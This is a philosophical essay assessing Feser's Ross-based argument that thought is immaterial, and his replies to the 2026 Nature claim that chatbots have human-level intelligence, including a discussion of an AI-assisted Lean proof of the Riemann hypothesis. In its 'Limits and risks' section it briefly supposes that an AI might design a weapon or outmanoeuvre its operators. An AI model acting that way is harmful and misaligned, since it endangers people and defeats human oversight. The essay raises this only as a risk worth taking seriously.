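Kripke's sceptic attacked inner speech and mental images as well as behaviour, so Feser has to explain why thoughts are not equally indeterminate. Since he distinguishes concepts from images and regards images as bodily, he can concede that images are indeterminate. He defends the determinacy of concepts with a distinction from Scholastic logic between material and formal signs. A *material sign*, such as smoke, a barber's pole or a written word, is also something other than a sign. We can describe the pole's stripes without knowing that it stands for a barber's shop, and it could have stood for something else. A *formal sign*, such as a concept, has no nature apart from its meaning, so we cannot ask whether that same concept might have meant quus. Feser argues that there must be formal signs, because if every sign got its meaning from another, as words in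 a dictionary do, the explanation would never end.

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic kind of state, and called it "desperate". He found it mysterious that a finite state in a finite mind could have only one interpretation. Feser replies that this objection assumes we must explain meaning in terms of something else, and that a mystery is better than a contradiction.

But a materialist could say it is a basic fact that certain brain states mean addition. Searle's view was close to this. Feser would answer that a brain state has a chemistry and a location as well as a meaning, so it is only a material sign. Much depends on this answer, but the calculator gives it little support. We already knew that a calculator's symbols get their meaning from us, and the dispute is over whether the same is true of everything physical.

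Feser does argue against particular theories of how brain states get their meaning. On a causal theory, a symbol in the brain means "triangle" if triangles typically cause it. He borrows the philosopher John Haldane's objection that every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three sides, so the same objects cause both symbols although the concepts differ. A causal theorist could reply that we build these concepts from simpler ones, "angle" and "side", which have different causes. Brian Leftow suggests that the content of a thought might depend on both the brain and its surroundings. In response, Feser treats the two as one large machine and asks again whether its next output comes from adding or from a malfunction in a system that quadds.

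Dillard worried that if thoughts are immaterial, we could never know what anyone else was thinking, since we observe only bodies and behaviour. We might not even know whether we ourselves were adding yesterday. Feser replies that knowing other minds is a problem for everyone, including Dillard, and that we can remember our past thoughts as well as our past behaviour. His reply seems right, but it leaves us without a test for which things have determinate thoughts.

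### The argument from universals

Feser thinks Aquinas's older argument from the universality of concepts supports Ross's. He extends the contrast between a pictured circle and the concept of a circle to the brain. Even if thinking about circles produced a circular pattern of neural activity, the pattern would be only one more particular circle, and an imperfect one. Feser concludes that the concept is not material, since anything material is particular in this way.

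Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, accused Aquinas of a "content fallacy", which confuses what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. If Bob is thinking about a red sports car, it doesn't follow that his thought is red. Similarly, a thought about something universal and immaterial need not be universal or immaterial.

Feser replies that Aquinas did not make this mistake. On his reading, the universal circle applies to every circle without exception, which it could not do if it were material. Our thoughts about circles also apply to every circle, so they cannot be material either. Ross's version of the argument uses determinacy instead of universality.

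This form of argument is valid, but the printed word "circle" is a particular patch of ink, and it also applies to every circle. Feser would say that the ink does so only because we use it that way. He may be right, but then universality alone does not show that a thought is immaterial. He also needs the claim that nothing physical can have a general meaning of its own, which is the point already in dispute over brain states.

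### Would natural ends make a difference?

Dillard uses cell division to question what counts as physical. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes. Dillard invented "schmitosis", which is like mitosis for the first 10ⁿ divisions but produces different chromosomes after that. The lower-level physical facts fit both, he says, yet cells really do undergo mitosis, and mitosis is physical. So thinking might be physical too, even if we cannot determine its content from facts about neurons.

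Feser agrees with much of this, since it fits his own view of substances, but he says Dillard has confused irreducibility with indeterminacy. Ross's argument concerns meaning, and mitosis has no meaning. This answers the example, but Ross had applied his claim to physical processes generally, and even said that a falling body fits some rival function as well as it fits the law of falling bodies. If the claim is only that nothing physical has a determinate meaning, it comes much closer to simply denying that thoughts are physical, and needs a separate defence.

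Someone who believes in natural ends faces a further difficulty. In 2011 Dillard asked whether a match's tendency to produce flame rather than something else is a determinate physical process. Feser replied that being directed toward something is not the same as having one exact content. An ambiguous word, for example, points toward a small range of meanings without settling on one. He adds an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a structure in a dog's brain evolved to help it get meat. The dog will be equally satisfied with fresh meat, canned meat or a vegetable protein that tastes and smells the same. So there is no fact about whether the structure represents meat or merely something edible with that taste and smell.

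Vincent Torley, commenting on Feser's 2017 post, objected that a brain, unlike a computer, has ends of its own, so something in the brain might determine whether it is adding or quadding even if nothing in a computer does. In his post on Buechner, Feser had discussed the similar idea that a "telos in Nature" makes the brain follow the program for addition. He took it seriously but said it would not help materialists, because they would have to give up their conception of matter to accept it.

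That is a fair reply to a materialist, but it leaves a problem for Feser, because he thinks matter has natural ends. If one of those ends could make it a fact that the brain is adding, a physical process would be determinate. So he has to say that natural ends are always too imprecise to distinguish plus from quus. They might still be precise enough to make a sixth finger an error, so he can consistently believe in both natural ends and Ross's argument. But he can no longer say that nothing in a living thing settles what counts as a malfunction, as he says of calculators.

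The dog example makes it plausible that ends such as getting food are too coarse. But not all natural ends may be, because Aristotelians also hold that human beings are naturally directed toward knowing the truth. A brain that served that end would have to add, since quadding gives false answers to sums. Feser would presumably reply that only a creature with an intellect can have such an end, but that doesn't show that the intellect must be immaterial, which Ross's argument was supposed to prove.

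## Chatbots and the claim of human-level intelligence

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego published a Comment in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" They argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already do. Feser replied on his blog on 7 February.

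### The case in Nature

The four start from a common definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It must perform well in each of a range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Erika Johnson, in an account of the article for the University of California, reports that they do not require a machine to know everything or avoid every mistake, since no human being does. They compare the things chatbots make up to people's false memories. They also do not require a body that moves about, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

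They sort the evidence into levels of difficulty. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a San Diego study of March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. They said that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this was enough for general intelligence. Chen said that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too.

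*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, objects more to the question than to the answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Feser makes nearly the opposite objection. He thinks intelligence is one definite thing and that the authors never say what it is.

### Three complaints about the definition

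Feser first calls the definition circular. People often use "cognitive tasks" to mean tasks that require intelligence, in which case the definition relies on the concept it is meant to define. Listing the tasks instead of calling them "cognitive" would answer this objection fairly easily.

He also finds the definition too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can "prove" that he has found gold when he may only have pyrite. Similarly, if intelligence is defined only by what a system can do, a good enough imitation will count as the real thing. The authors treat calculators and chess programs as narrow intelligences, but critics of AI regard these too as mimicry, and a good definition should help us decide who is right.

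Finally, he says that the definition misses the essence of intelligence. Scholastics distinguish a thing's essence from its "proper accidents", the features that follow from it. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water shares those features despite having a different composition. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the intellect's power to form concepts and reason with them. Ability in mathematics or language follows from that power, which is why immaturity or brain damage can block the ability in someone who still has the power. One reader of the post replied that circumstances can also stop a person from forming concepts or reasoning, so this test doesn't distinguish the essence from its proper accidents. Another noted that heavy water is an awkward example because it is a type of water.

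The authors would probably say that the breadth is deliberate. They call intelligence a "functional property", meaning that it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, and they add that an intelligent system need not share our cognitive architecture. Feser says one could defend a stone's intelligence in the same way. This seems unfair, because a stone fails even the conversational level. But he is right that the authors need an argument for functionalism and that a list of achievements does not provide it.

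Feser's own definition does not settle the dispute either, because a functionalist could accept it and say that a chatbot forms concepts when it sorts new cases correctly and reasons when it draws the right conclusions. A reader of the version in Catholic World Report accused Feser of begging the question, as he says the authors do. The charge is fair if we take the post alone. Without the argument he takes from Ross, the post gives a functionalist little reason to change sides. Feser refers readers to *Immortal Souls* for a fuller treatment.

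### The Turing test

In Turing's test of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Feser thinks that all the evidence in the *Nature* article amounts to a "stale appeal" to this test. The test concerns what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent, while Feser wants to know what would make it intelligent. He says that a defender could make the test relevant only through verificationism, the view that a claim means nothing unless we can check it, or scientism, the view that only science gives us knowledge. Critics of these doctrines usually reply that we can't check verificationism itself and that science can't show scientism to be true.

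This argument works against someone who says that intelligence *is* the ability to pass the test. Chen and his colleagues can make the weaker claim that good performance is evidence of intelligence, which requires neither doctrine and is how we judge strangers. Feser could reply that we also know strangers are human, but Cutter's aliens are not, and we would have to judge them by what they did.

The evidence in *Nature* also differs from Turing's in an important way, because it includes solving mathematics problems, which does not depend on fooling a judge. ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s, gave some users the impression that it understood them, mostly by turning their own remarks into questions. A reader of Feser's post observed that such a program exploits human biases and can do little else. A program cannot solve a mathematics problem that way, though solving one is still only behaviour.

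### Magicians and Tinkertoys

Feser's main claim is that we already know AI is not intelligent, because we know what kind of method it uses. Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, so however good the trick, we know it is not magic, because methods of that kind can only produce an imitation. Feser says the same of computers, which engineers design to produce the effects of intelligence by means that require no intelligence in the machine.

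He had developed the analogy in a 2019 blog post, which the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys*. The analogy starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Feser agrees that people might be unable to tell the two apart, but denies that the technology would then *be* magic. He then explains that computers exploit a parallel between logical relations and causal ones, as in an AND gate.

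A computer does not need electricity. In the 1970s, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used Tinkertoys, a construction set of wooden rods and spools, to build one that played noughts and crosses. Feser says that, apart from its designers' intentions, such a machine is only sticks moving around "as stupidly as if they had been tossed down the stairs". In his view, the currents in an electronic computer have no more meaning than those in a toaster, and all the intelligence is in the people who design and use the computer.

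The Tinkertoy example helps correct our tendency to be impressed by electronics, but it may also mislead, because we picture something small. A Tinkertoy machine that could run a modern language model would be too large to imagine, and our intuitions about a few sticks may not apply to it.

The analogy with magic has a more serious weakness. Magic by definition involves something beyond ordinary causes, so once we learn that a magician used a trapdoor, we know the trick wasn't magic. Intelligence is not defined that way, and the two sides disagree about whether ordinary physical causes can produce it.

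One reader posted a reply to Feser in which Claude pointed out that a neuron also responds only to electrical and chemical inputs, without grasping the meaning of any thought. Another reader, who works in neuroscience, answered that this is why Thomists think the intellect is immaterial. The answer is consistent, but it weakens Feser's claim that the unintelligence of AI is a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about its methods. If brains use methods of the same general kind, the point holds only if brains cannot think by themselves either, and that claim is neither simple nor widely accepted.

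The first reader then had Claude argue the other side. Claude defended Feser just as fluently, and added that a genuine intellect holds a position because of reasons, while it had been responding to a prompt. Another reader objected that this assumes a prompt is not a kind of reason. Arguing both sides also does not show a lack of intellect, since barristers can do it.

### Machine learning and the word "betrayal"

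In older AI, programmers wrote the rules that a system followed. In machine learning, they write a procedure that adjusts very many numerical settings until the system does well on examples. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. Feser thinks this change makes no difference, because the procedure still responds only to syntax. It works because syntax and meaning are correlated. People who write "love" are usually expressing the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word will often seem to have the concept. Sometimes people use the word without expressing the concept, or express the concept without the word, and then the program may make mistakes. More data might prevent these mistakes, but Feser says this would only make the simulation more convincing.

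He gave a similar example in his 2019 City Journal review of *The AI Delusion*, a book by the economist Gary Smith. A computer that searches stories for the word "betrayal" will miss a story of betrayal that doesn't use the word, and will wrongly pick out stories that use the word but aren't about betrayal. Smith says that calling this intelligence is like calling tree climbing a form of flight. The review also covers image recognition, which, unlike the word search, uses machine learning. One system misidentified a man because of his oddly coloured glasses, and another mistook a series of black and yellow lines for a school bus. Feser concluded that such software responds to arrangements of pixels and never sees a face *as* a face.

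The "betrayal" example is out of date, since a current chatbot can usually recognise a story of betrayal even when the word does not appear. Feser had said that expecting refinements to remove such glitches misses the point, because the glitches show that the software is not doing what we do. But if the failures were evidence for this claim, the later successes should be some evidence against it. The 2026 post is more careful, since Feser allows that refinements may work, but he still says that being "tripped up" reveals a program's lack of understanding.

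A reader of Feser's blog post *Review of Smith's The AI Delusion* (2019) asked about word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Someone replied that the program would also produce results for gibberish such as "aaaa bbbb cccc". This shows that the method doesn't need meaningful text, but it may still learn something about meaning from text that has some. Words with related meanings tend to get similar numbers, which helps to explain why newer systems do so much better than a search for "betrayal". Feser can accept all this and still say that representing how words are related is not the same as understanding what any of them means.

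In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil says that our minds work by recognising patterns. He describes the outer layer of the brain as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, some of which respond to the strokes of a letter, others to whole letters, and others to words. Feser reviewed the book for *First Things* in 2013 under the title "Kurzweil's Phantasms". As the title suggests, he thinks such a theory confuses concepts with mental images. Kurzweil could reply that a recogniser which responds to triangles of every shape is not much like an image of one triangle. Feser would then have to rely on Ross's argument that nothing physical has one exact meaning.

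Kurzweil also expects that people will one day copy their minds into computers. This could not work on Feser's principles, because the copy would reproduce the brain's organisation, and he does not think the intellect consists in that. The copy might talk just as the person did and insist that the transfer had succeeded, but Feser would have to regard it as another chatbot and conclude that anyone who gave up their body for it had died.

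### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A result like this plausibly belongs at the top level in the *Nature* article, which did not say that any model had reached that level.

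It also shows where the comparison with magicians fails. A magician who appears to saw a woman in half hasn't cut anyone, but when Claude and Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, it has been proved, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

Feser replies with the analogy of a magician who claims to mend a broken leg by magic but secretly has a surgeon do it. The leg really is mended, but not by magic. Likewise, the proof can be real even though the machine did no reasoning. A reader of his post made a similar point about a music box, which produces real music without being a musician. This reply is consistent, and Ross would have agreed with it, but it means that only the thinking is simulated, not the mathematics.

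The claim that all the intelligence is in the designers and users is also harder to defend in this case. A music box plays a tune that somebody composed, and a calculator follows a method that its designers understood, but nobody at Anthropic had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to build into Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Penn and Teller know how their tricks work, whereas Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, said of language models generally that "we do not understand why we were successful".

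Feser could answer that people supply the meaning of the symbols, though not the discovery. The 17 million lines are about prime numbers only because people made Lean a language for mathematics. That seems a better version of his claim, but it is weaker than saying that all the intelligence is in the people.

The proof assistant Lean complicates Feser's account of why machines make mistakes. On that account, they err because words such as "love" are only a rough guide to the concepts they express. In a formal language like Lean's, the designers choose the rules so that correct steps from true premises always lead to true conclusions, and a computer can check the steps by their form alone. Syntax is then a perfect guide to what follows from what, so a machine need not make mistakes of this kind. Someone must still recognize that the final line of a proof states, for example, the Riemann hypothesis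 and not something else, and Feser would say that only an intellect can do that.

Feser can deny that the dispute is about which hypothesis best explains the evidence, as he does, if he is certain that no physical process grasps meaning. Someone who thinks Ross's argument is probably right, but isn't certain, should still give the proof some weight. It is hard to say how much, because Ross's view never implied that machines would fail at mathematics. The proof is a bigger problem for people who thought that a machine without understanding could not do mathematics at this level.

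### Limits and risks

Another reader of the 2026 post asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence and so will always be beyond computers. Somebody replied that the question had nothing to do with the argument. Feser names no such behaviour in the post. He came closer in the Smith review, where he said that a computer cannot distinguish bogus correlations from significant ones. His example was a match between temperatures in an obscure Australian town and American stock prices. He argued that a person knows nothing plausibly connects the two, but a computer lacks the concepts needed to see this, although a chatbot today would easily dismiss the match as a coincidence.

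Feser ends the review by saying Smith shows that the danger lies in machines staying "infinitely dumber" than people, not in their overtaking us. Large data sets contain many coincidences, which people who trust computers too much mistake for discoveries. Feser blames this mistake for bad investment advice and many scientific results that other researchers cannot repeat.

Trusting machines too much is a real danger, and it may grow as they become more convincing. But Feser's argument about understanding gives us no reason to dismiss the harm machines could do themselves. If a machine can do any task without an intellect, it might design a weapon or outmanoeuvre its operators without one. A commenter in 2019 noted that ants farm and build colonies without having the concept of either. Feser would deny that a machine literally wants anything, but a heat-seeking missile can hit an aircraft without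 wanting to. Danks told Johnson that he was concerned about AI systems that could dramatically affect the world without a human being in between, and he could have that concern even if Feser were right about everything else.

The same applies to employment. A reader of the reprinted post remarked that many jobs, perhaps most, do not require human-level intelligence. For example, an employer who wants accurate accounts may not mind whether the person or machine that prepared them understood them.

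### Feser in Catholic debate

Catholic World Report reprinted the 2026 post in slightly different form, which brought it to readers with a religious interest in the question. Egnor's article clearly takes up Feser's argument, and Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* recommended the Smith review. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, appeared a year before Feser's post. It treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created human beings in his image. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, summarised its message as being that AI is a tool which "performs tasks, but it does not think". Feser would agree, but Catholics had held similar views of the intellect for centuries before him, so the agreement is not evidence that he influenced the document.

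The debate grew after the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on protecting the human person in the time of AI. Hochschild (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, argued that the encyclical had raised questions about the nature of consciousness that we can no longer avoid. Meghan Sullivan (2026), in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, wrote that our minds do more than process information, because they grasp truth, goodness and beauty. Feser says something similar about the intellect.

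Randall Smith makes a different argument in Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026). Relying on the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Ragnar Fjelland, he argues that experts know more than they can put into words, so nobody can turn their expertise into rules for a machine. He expects such limits to persist however the technology develops. Unlike Feser's argument, this one predicts what machines will fail to do. It is more persuasive about older systems, which needed explicit rules, than about machine learning, which can pick up skills from examples even when nobody has put those skills into rules.

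David Delaney, in Catholic World Report's *AI "Consciousness" and the Loss of the Human Person* (2026), criticises Anthropic for treating Claude's possible welfare as worth protecting. He fears that people will end up serving the machine. He also complains that the hosts of a popular technology podcast insisted that Claude is only software but did little to explain why a machine cannot become a person. Feser's argument about the intellect is one such explanation. But it does not address Anthropic's worry that Claude might suffer, because on Feser's own view a creature can suffer without an intellect.
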